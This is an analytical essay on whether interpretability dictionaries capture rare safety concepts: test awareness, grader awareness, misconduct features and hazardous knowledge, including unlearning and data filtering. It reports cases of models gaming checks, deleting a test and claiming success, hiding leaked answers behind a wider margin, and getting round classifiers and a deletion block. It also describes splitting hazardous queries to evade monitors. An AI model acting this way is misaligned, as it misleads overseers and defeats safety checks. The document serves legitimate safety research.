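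People wrote very little about testing language models before 2023, so the concept of a model being tested would be rare by any measure on web text from that period. Training can make the concept common in activations without adding text about it. In reinforcement learning, the model does many artificial tasks, and representing what the scorer will check helps it score well. Suppose a trillion tokens of web text mention the concept once per 100 million tokens, or 10,000 times. If the model then produces 10 billion tokens in reinforcement learning and represents the concept on one in 1,000, that adds 10 million occurrences. A dictionary trained on the web text would still be likely to miss the concept, and the concept's activation density on web pages could stay close to zero.

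Training text is also changing. Claude Opus 5 has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, so its training data could include detailed public accounts of how earlier Claude models recognized tests. These accounts make test awareness a topic concept, much as stories about rogue machines did for dangerous AI.

### Tests and real work compared

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners, provides the best published estimate of how often a model represents its situation as a test. Anthropic used an activation verbalizer, a language model that receives the activation at one token and writes a short description of it. Researchers train a verbalizer alongside another model that has to rebuild the activation from the description alone, so a description is useful only if it preserves information. This method doesn't require researchers to choose a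 concept in advance or work from a fixed list of features. The descriptions can include invented details, so Anthropic treats a concept as solidly established only if it recurs, especially across several tokens.

The researchers applied the verbalizer to automated behavioral audits, in which an AI investigator puts the model through invented scenarios. They removed scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring. They then used the verbalizer to describe the activation at the colon that opens each of the model's turns, which often contains information about the coming reply. In 83.0% of turns, neither the description nor the reply suggested a test. In 9.4%, the signs were ambiguous. The remaining 7.6% showed awareness of being tested, and in most of these the model did not mention it.

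As a control, the researchers ran the same check on 465 sessions of Anthropic staff using Claude Code, its coding assistant. Seven of about 2,700 turns (roughly 0.3%) showed signs of test awareness in the activations, and the model never mentioned being tested. The rate in audits was about 25 times as high. Some of the seven cases could be errors by the verbalizer, since these sessions were not tests. Anthropic notes that the model might mistake real work for a test more often when the stakes are higher.

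If a turn averages 500 tokens and the representation is active only at the opening colon, these rates imply densities of about one token in 6,600 in the audits and one in 190,000 in Claude Code. Under the noun rule, a dictionary would need about 6,600 alive features to have an even chance of including the concept if it were trained on audits, and about 190,000 if it were trained on coding sessions. Both dictionaries would be small by current standards. The true densities are probably higher, because the representation may also be active on other tokens. Test awareness is therefore rare in ordinary coding work, as it should be, but not so rare that a dictionary trained on the model's conversations should miss it.

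In one audit, the model played a shopping assistant for an illegal online market, and a user tried to buy enriched uranium. The model refused and wrote about nuclear proliferation, without indicating that it recognized a test. The verbalizer described the same turns as a safety evaluation with a manipulative user. In another audit, the model gently offered crisis-line details to a bank customer whose questions suggested suicidal thoughts, while the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned an assessment against a rubric. The model behaved well in both cases, but we can't tell from the descriptions whether it would have done the same for a real customer.

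To study that question, Anthropic suppressed the representations in an early version of the model. They built three directions from paired prompts, one for recognizing a test, one for being monitored and one for behaving differently when observed. They subtracted each direction from the activations at every layer, at a tenth of the typical activation strength. As a control, they did the same with directions built from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving.

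Suppression made the model mention tests less and misbehave moderately more. The largest effect was on cooperation with harmful requests. The average deception score rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10. The model still misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without suppression. Recognizing a test therefore seems to make the model more cautious about misuse, and there is little sign that it hides a tendency to deceive. However, suppression at this strength may leave much of the recognition intact, and stronger changes began to produce unusual outputs.

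### A grader the dictionary did not contain

Anthropic found a narrower kind of situational knowledge in training transcripts, where Mythos Preview represented a grader that its written reasoning never mentioned. In one task, the model used macros even though the instructions forbade them, and defined an unused variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". At those tokens, the verbalizer described a trick aimed at automated checks.

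In another task, the model was told to make five failing tests pass without modifying test files. Its fix broke a previously passing test, so it deleted that test's file and later reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader on about 10% of the tokens, including worry about a penalty for deleting tests. A dictionary feature for knowingly breaking rules was active, but Anthropic found no feature for awareness of a grader. It suspects this is a limitation of the dictionary, which may be too small to have learned one.

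If the verbalizer is right, the concept is frequent in the activations here but missing from the dictionary. The dictionary's size alone seems unlikely to explain the absence. If one in 1,000 transcripts in its training text resembled this one, the concept would be active on about one token in 10,000, and the noun rule would predict a feature for it in a dictionary with only about 10,000 alive features. It seems more likely that the training text contained very few such transcripts, or that the dictionary splits the concept among features for scores, tests and rules.

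The verbalizer, a language model that describes activations in words, could also be wrong. According to the system prompt in this task, most of the reward came from making the failing tests pass. The verbalizer might infer a grader from that context even if the activations did not represent one at each token. Anthropic trusts the signal because it appeared on so many tokens, but an error caused by the context would also recur on many tokens. The researchers did not test whether the representation of a grader affected the model's behavior.

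The same theme appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. A Claude-based investigator compared verbalizer descriptions with the model's written reasoning, looking for mismatches in transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model. The first theme on the resulting list was that the model represented a task as a graded evaluation. In an expense audit whose prompt mentioned no grading, Opus 5 noticed that it was about to count one receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap, while the descriptions suggested that "the grader likely won't care". The final report counted the receipt twice without noting the overlap.

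The descriptions also repeatedly linked self-preservation to memory files, which the model could leave for its own later sessions. They did so in the third person, as one might label a document, and Anthropic did not find this concerning. In a third case, the model bypassed a block on deleting rows from a database. Just before it acted, the descriptions suggested that the user had already approved, though no approval appears in the transcript. If the descriptions are accurate, a monitor for deception would have detected little, because the model represented its action as permitted.

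The card gives no rates for these themes, and a rate among flagged transcripts would not be a good measure of ordinary use. The card also contains tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In scenarios where the model acts as a research agent and could sabotage safety research, Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.8% of runs. When the institute asked it to tell real deployment transcripts from synthetic copies, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7, an earlier model. The institute attributes the low rate of unprompted mentions mainly to more realistic scenarios. A model may therefore be able to recognize a test far more often than it mentions one, but an ability it shows when asked may not be active in every conversation.

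### Features active during the model's own misconduct

In the bluffing game, features labeled as related to deception were mostly inactive while models lied. Anthropic's observations of Mythos Preview look different. During the model's training, Anthropic monitored features for concepts chosen in advance, including deception, reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) and distress. It flagged a transcript when a feature's peak strength was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. In one flagged episode, the model searched the file system for files that might contain the grading criteria while a feature for strategic manipulation was active.

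Many of the flags were uninteresting because the model was only reading about a feature's concept or writing fiction, and a Claude-based process had to remove these groups of transcripts. The same features evidently respond both to topics and to the model's own conduct, which supports the idea that models reuse what they learn from stories.

The cases from real coding sessions are more informative because the text often revealed little. In one, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was right, then planned a workaround in which the user would add the setting later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active as it wrote this plan, although the plan did not mention concealment. The verbalizer's output, however, suggested that the model represented its workaround as legitimate. The active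 features matched what the model was doing but did not show that it considered this wrong.

Another case contains something close to a control. An early version of Mythos Preview had instructions not to read certain database records, but it accidentally wrote a search that was too broad, and the results included the answer to its task. No worrying features were active while it wrote the search, but features for cheating and for possessing privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. The model then submitted the leaked value and widened its stated margin of error so that the result would not look suspicious. Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active as it did this. However, the model also wrote in its reasoning that the range should look plausible, so these last features could have been responding to the text.

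These features can affect behavior in surprising ways. In a session where the model was searching for login credentials, strengthening the feature for unsafe and risky code made the model stop and refuse. Weakening that feature also reduced the searching, because the model continued the task by ordinary means. Anthropic thinks such features represent both the forbidden action and its wrongness. Suppressing a feature for wrongdoing might therefore sometimes remove the model's reason to refuse.

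Misconduct of this kind is rare in use. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored inside the company. If outputs average 1,000 tokens and the relevant feature is active on 50 tokens in each output with such an attempt, its density is at most about one token in 200,000. That is not rare for a feature in a large dictionary. The rate covers only attempts that the monitoring caught, and Anthropic thinks the model made them to finish the user's task rather than to pursue a goal of its own. A feature representing a hidden goal could have a far lower density.

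### Representations that a model could put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey et al., 2026), another Anthropic paper, introduces the Jacobian lens, a tool for examining what a model could say at a given moment, whether or not it does. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, explains that the lens measures the average causal effect of activations on the model's eventual output across many contexts, which identifies the concepts the model is "poised to verbalize".

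Suppose that pushing the activations slightly in one direction makes the word "grader" more likely later on, averaged over thousands of conversations. The lens would then list "grader" whenever the activations point that way, even if the model goes on to write only about receipts. Averaging keeps effects that hold in general and removes those specific to a single text.

The paper argues that these concepts form a special set that the model can report, bring up deliberately, use for the unwritten steps of its reasoning and pass to many other computations. Most of the model's processing happens outside this set. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who proposed a similar theory of the human brain, comment on the paper in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* and place the reportable concepts in a band of the model's middle layers.

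This suggests that some unspoken intentions may be easier to find than others. To mislead a user over many steps, a model would probably have to keep track of what it is hiding, and the concepts involved could appear in this set even if the model never writes them. The lens could list them as common words such as "hide" or "suspicious", without a dictionary feature for deception. But if months of training had made flattery a habit, the model might flatter users through automatic processing, and the lens might show nothing about flattery. An intention that takes a whole sentence to state could also be hard to recognize from a few concepts.

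Training could also make the lens less useful. The lens depends on a representation's effect on later words. If a developer penalized a model whenever it wrote about being tested, that effect might weaken, though the model could still recognize tests. This is speculation, but it is a reason to be careful about using what models write as a training signal. Anthropic says it never trained Mythos Preview directly on the strengths of the features it monitored.

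### Why the published cases can't measure rarity

Like the published list of safety features in Claude 3 Sonnet, the examples in system cards come from searches that started with a concept or a suspicion. Anthropic listed the concepts to monitor before it looked for their features, though it added others it noticed along the way. It also examined transcripts that other monitors had flagged, and it illustrated test awareness in Mythos Preview with four cases in which two tools agreed. These are sensible ways to find problems, but each favors concepts that researchers had already thought of and representations strong enough to notice.

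Because of the 1% threshold, the rate of flags alone can't show how often the model represents deception. If the training transcripts resembled the reference set, each feature would flag about one transcript in 100, whether its concept was common or almost absent. A rising number of flags could still reveal a change over time.

Suggestive features are also easy to find after the fact. Suppose 200 features are active on each token and one feature in 1,000 has a label that sounds like wrongdoing. If the active features were a random sample, a transcript of 1,000 tokens would contain about 200 activations of such features, and a researcher who already knew that the model had misbehaved could pick out the most fitting ones. Active features are not a random sample, and the cheating features were quiet before the accidental database search, which suggests that they were responding to something.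 But a convincing case would compare the same features across many similar sessions in which nothing went wrong.

In principle, the overlap between two imperfect tools can be used to estimate how many cases both miss. Suppose each tool flags 100 turns as showing test awareness, and 20 turns are flagged by both. If neither tool raises false alarms and the two miss cases independently, each finds about a fifth of the cases. There would then be about 500 cases in total, and both tools would have missed about 320 of them. In the Mythos Preview audits, the probe for test awareness was noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results. This could mean that both tools miss many cases, or equally that one of them raises many false alarms.

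The tools may also share blind spots, which would make such an estimate too low. The essay *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates test awareness in that model, and that most of its evaluators come from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The verbalizer for Mythos Preview was an earlier version of the same model. If that version could not easily put some aspect of its situation into words, its descriptions might omit it, and nothing would prompt a Claude-based judge to check for it.

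The verbalizer's output had pointed to a grader, which is how Anthropic learned that the dictionary for Mythos Preview had no feature for one. The card would not have included a concept that both tools missed and that had no visible effect on the model's behavior.

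## Experiments on narrow hazardous knowledge

Anthropic's monitoring of its production models covered concepts such as cheating, concealment and being tested, so it probably provides little evidence about hazardous facts. Of the four kinds of safety concept, these facts are the most likely to be rare in text. People often write about weapons, but a particular laboratory result may appear in only a few papers and the reviews that cite them. It is harder to tell whether such facts are also rare in activations, because a model can know a fact without having a feature for it.

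### A fact as a link between ordinary concepts

A topic can stay active throughout a long passage, whereas a fact connects two things, as in "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". If a model gave every fact its own direction, it would need 1,000 directions to record which instrument each of 1,000 musicians plays. It could instead store many details about each musician in one vector and learn a general rule for reading the instrument from that vector.

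Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for such rules in three open models whose training text is public. They approximated the model's own computation by

o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the activation at the musician's name in a middle layer, and o is the final activation, from which the model predicts the instrument. W is a table of weights and b is a fixed vector. The researchers calculated W by averaging the Jacobian from s to o over eight examples, much as the Jacobian lens averages over many contexts, so the rule is the same for every musician. To test the rule, they used it to edit s, for example to change the model's prediction for Miles Davis from "trumpet" to "guitar", and recorded how often such edits worked. They considered a relation nearly perfectly linear if more than 90% of the edits worked.

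A hazardous fact could have the same form, linking an organism to one of its properties, both common in ordinary biology texts. When the model recalled the fact, features for the organism, the property and scientific prose might be active, but none would be specific to the fact. The general feature for biological weapons might be inactive too, since a technical paper need not mention weapons. Only the combination would then be rare, and even a complete dictionary would have no feature for it. This is an extrapolation, because Merullo and colleagues studied harmless relations, such as those between countries and their currencies or companies and their chief executives.

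### How often a fact has to appear

Merullo and colleagues also counted how often the two names in each fact appeared in the same stretch of training text, which for the OLMo models meant searching about 2 trillion tokens. This count predicted how well the linear rule worked (a correlation of 0.82) better than the frequency of either name alone. The rule worked reliably when the pairs in a relation appeared together, on average, at least this often:

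| Model | Average joint appearances |
|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | About 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | About 2,000 |
| OLMo 1B | About 4,000 |

Relations above the threshold had reliable rules whether an OLMo model had seen 41 billion tokens or 2 trillion, so the number of appearances seems to matter rather than their share of the text. Dictionary coverage, by contrast, seems to depend on share. A thousand appearances in 2 trillion tokens is one in 2 billion, about 170 times rarer than the rarest nouns that the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary is likely to include. If both patterns hold, longer training gives a model clean representations of a growing number of rare facts, while a dictionary of fixed size gets no closer to having features for them.

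Models can also know facts that appear far less often than the threshold. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, yet OLMo 7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when given five examples in its prompt. Only 44% of the edits worked, so the model probably doesn't use one simple rule for all stars. The average of 21 may also hide a few famous stars with many mentions. Still, a tool that looks for directions could easily miss knowledge of this kind, even when the model answers correctly.

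The researchers then used how well the linear rules worked to estimate how often a name appeared in training. For single names, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time. For pairs of names, it was barely better than always guessing the average. An auditor could therefore use this method to tell roughly whether a model was trained on much text about a subject, but not whether it was trained on a particular fact.

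### Removing knowledge with dictionary features

If a dictionary had features for individual hazardous facts, deleting those features should remove the facts and leave other knowledge intact. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove knowledge this way from two small chat models in Google's Gemma family. They used the biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark that serves as a less sensitive stand-in for hazardous knowledge. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options, which left 172 of 1,273 for the older model.

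The researchers' main example was a feature that activates on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. One benchmark question asks why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats that live near people. The feature was active mainly on the correct option, which mentions selective pressure from human activity. When the researchers set the feature to zero, the model still gave the correct answer more than 99% probability. When they forced the feature to about −20, the model switched to a wrong answer with equal confidence.

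The feature evidently represents a broad topic in evolutionary biology, and the model doesn't need it to answer this question. A feature's strength is never negative in normal use, so setting it to −20 puts the activations in an unnatural state. The researchers tested whether the feature's direction mattered by pushing a random feature to a large negative value whenever a biology feature was active. In the newer model, this removed much less knowledge than pushing the biology features themselves. In the older model, it worked equally well, so the biology features there may have contributed only by detecting the subject.

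Pushing ten features at once removed a significant share of the newer model's correct answers. It also hurt performance on unrelated exam questions more than RMU, a method that retrains the model to scramble its activations on hazardous text. The unrelated questions covered history, geography, computer science and human aging, so they didn't test harmless biology, where we would expect the most damage.

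Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, did measure that damage. They selected features that were much more active on abstracts about advanced virology than on general biology. They then finetuned the model to keep those features inactive on virology text while changing its activations on general biology as little as possible. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B, where guessing would give 25%:

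| Model | Hazardous biology questions | School and college biology |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3% | 76.8% |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% |
| ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% |

ELM retrains a model so that its predictions on a hazardous subject resemble those for a harmless one. CRISP did the least damage to harmless biology, which suggests that a dictionary separates virology from the rest of biology fairly well, though school biology is far from virology. The researchers also asked the models to write about subjects that included nearby harmless ones, such as infection, and rated the fluency of the text from 0 to 2. CRISP averaged 0.77, compared with 1.24 for the original model, so the edit affected ordinary writing close to the hazardous subject.

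*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) attributes some of the earlier method's weakness to intervening on features wherever they are active, and proposes intervening only in the right context. None of these methods needs a feature for a particular fact, because blocking a subject also makes the facts within it inaccessible.

### Filtering the training text

Developers can also try to prevent a model from learning the facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. Their simplest filter removed every document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms, or 8.42% of about 410 million documents. Because some models can guess many WMDP answers from the options alone, the researchers removed the questions where this was possible. They also wrote a version of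 the test in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the list of options.

With this filter, accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell from 43.0% to 35.4%. On the version without options, it fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, which is no better than guessing. The average score on four general tests barely changed, from 56.1% to 55.5%. The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge, even after 10,000 steps of finetuning on 300 million tokens of related scientific text. Methods that suppress knowledge after training failed much sooner. The filtered models therefore probably lacked the facts, whereas suppression seems to leave them in place.

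In a similar experiment at Anthropic, described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a loss of a third of the model's advantage over guessing, and did not drop significantly on any of the harmless tests. The researchers did not report what share of the text they removed. Finding the right documents was also difficult. A classifier based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at sorting artificial test documents, but using it as a second check on the real training text slightly increased the model's hazardous knowledge.

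Filtering out individual tokens may work better than filtering out whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and found that token filtering did less damage to other knowledge. For their largest models, it slowed the learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute would have. They used sparse autoencoders to help label the medical tokens, a task for which topic features are enough. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative in which training directs biology knowledge into a reserved group of parameters that developers can later delete. In models trained on Wikipedia, this gave a better trade-off between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than filtering out the biology articles did.

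Filters work better on some kinds of safety concepts than others. O'Brien and colleagues point out that removing toxic and generally harmful text has not reliably made models safer and has sometimes made them easier to trick. They suggest that a fact is precise and comes from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency such as complying with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular document. This supports treating hazardous facts as rare and a willingness to do harm as common.

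Counts from public text may also overstate how often these facts appear in the training data of production models, since developers may filter them out. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered the training text of its open-weight model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It also quotes Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, on how little developers disclose about such filters.

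### From a flagged share to a single fact

Nobody seems to have counted mentions of individual hazardous facts, but we can estimate their frequency from the share of text that a filter flags. O'Brien and colleagues trained one version of their models with a stricter definition of hazardous text, in which a classifier reviewed the documents that the keyword list had caught. It removed 0.94% of the documents, or about 3.9 million. The estimate needs four assumptions:

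- Half of the flagged documents are false positives, which leaves 1.9 million.
- Each remaining document states ten specialist facts.
- The subject contains 100,000 such facts.
- All of them are equally common.

The documents then contain about 19 million statements, or roughly 190 for each fact. The text has about 500 billion tokens, so each fact appears about once in 2.6 billion tokens. Under the noun rule, a dictionary would need around 2.6 billion alive features, over 200 times as many as the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary has.

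The false-positive rate and the number of facts are guesses, and the result changes a great deal with them:

| Case | Documents on the subject | Distinct facts | Mentions per fact | Frequency of one fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | All 8.42% that the keyword list flagged | 10,000 | About 35,000 | One in 14 million tokens |
| Middle | Half of the 0.94% | 100,000 | About 190 | One in 2.6 billion tokens |
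| Rare | A tenth of the 0.94% | 1 million | About 4 | One in 130 billion tokens |

The fact would be near the limit of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary only in the first case, which is unrealistic because the keyword list flagged many irrelevant documents. Assuming that all facts are equally common also makes a typical fact look too frequent. If the frequencies of the 100,000 facts in the middle case followed Zipf's law, a few facts would appear very often, and the median fact would appear about 32 times, or once in 16 billion tokens. A finding that authors had deliberately described vaguely would be rarer still.

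In the middle case, 190 mentions are well below the 1,000 at which OLMo 7B reliably formed linear rules, but well above the 21 joint appearances of stars and constellations. A model of that size might therefore know the fact without a clean linear representation of it. In 20 trillion tokens of similar text, the fact would appear about 7,700 times, enough for a linear rule in all three models that Merullo and colleagues studied. But it would still appear only once per 2.6 billion tokens, so a dictionary trained on a sample of that text would be no more likely to include it.

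### Is it enough to monitor the topic?

Despite these numbers, a monitor may be able to use a feature for the broader subject instead of one for the specific fact. Any answer that states a hazardous fact about a virus is also about viruses, and even a small dictionary can represent that subject. The removal experiments support this, since Farrell and colleagues blocked answers to a variety of questions using ten features from a dictionary of only about 16,000.

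In *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a gate along these lines for two small models, using dictionaries trained on general text. The gate records how often each feature is active during a response, along with its highest strength overall and in the first 64 tokens. A linear classifier combines these figures, and when its score passes a threshold, the model answers "I don't know". Otherwise, the model behaves exactly as before. The gate reduced accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions more than retraining did, and scores on MMLU, a broad academic exam, stayed within 1% of the original.

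They also proved a simple guarantee. If the gate blocks an answer completely whenever it is triggered, then

average leakage ≤ miss rate × worst possible leakage

and the average damage to harmless answers has a matching limit that depends on the false-alarm rate. A gate that misses 2% of hazardous questions would therefore leak at most 2% of the worst case. However, both rates depend on the questions used to measure them. The guarantee doesn't apply to people who ask about the subject in a way that the test questions didn't include, and few questions on a general exam resemble the work of a security engineer, who would probably trigger more false alarms.

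Topic monitors share the false-alarm problem that limits deception probes, because harmless interest in a subject is far more common than harmful interest. If 1% of conversations concern infectious disease and one in a million seeks a hazardous fact, a monitor that flagged the whole subject would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every real case. A more careful classifier could review the flagged conversations, but it would have to be accurate. Even with a second stage, the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed an article about oil prices and an account of a college basketball tournament that both mentioned the COVID-19 pandemic.

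Dual-use questions are a harder problem because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask for the same fact in the same words. A feature for that fact would be active in both conversations. A larger dictionary would not help, because what matters is who is asking and why. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter dual-use knowledge out of its model and give only trusted users access to a database that contains it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a way to get versions of a model with different capabilities from a single training run, which would also let a company offer different versions to different users.

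A topic monitor can also fail when a user splits a project into harmless-looking fragments. Suppose someone needs ten pieces of information and asks for each in a separate conversation, phrased as an ordinary question about school or work. If the monitor has a 10% chance of flagging each question, it has a 65% chance of flagging at least one. But a single flag on a harmless-looking question would probably look like a false alarm. If the company linked the conversations and investigated anyone with two or more flags in ten, it would catch this user about 26% of the time. It would also investigate about 0.4% of ordinary users, if the monitor flagged 1% of their questions. These figures assume that flags are independent, and a careful user could make the conversations harder to link by opening ten accounts. A larger dictionary would not help, because the user combines the fragments only in their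 own notes and the model may never represent the hazardous combination.

Topic features are also a poor guide to what a model has learned. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions with passages containing the answers, and the models did well, although they had not learned the facts in training. Features for the subject would presumably have been active during this test, as they would in a model that had already learned the answers. To find out whether a model has learned a hazardous fact, a developer therefore has to test it without the passage, and preferably again after finetuning it on related text, in case the knowledge is present but hidden or suppressed.
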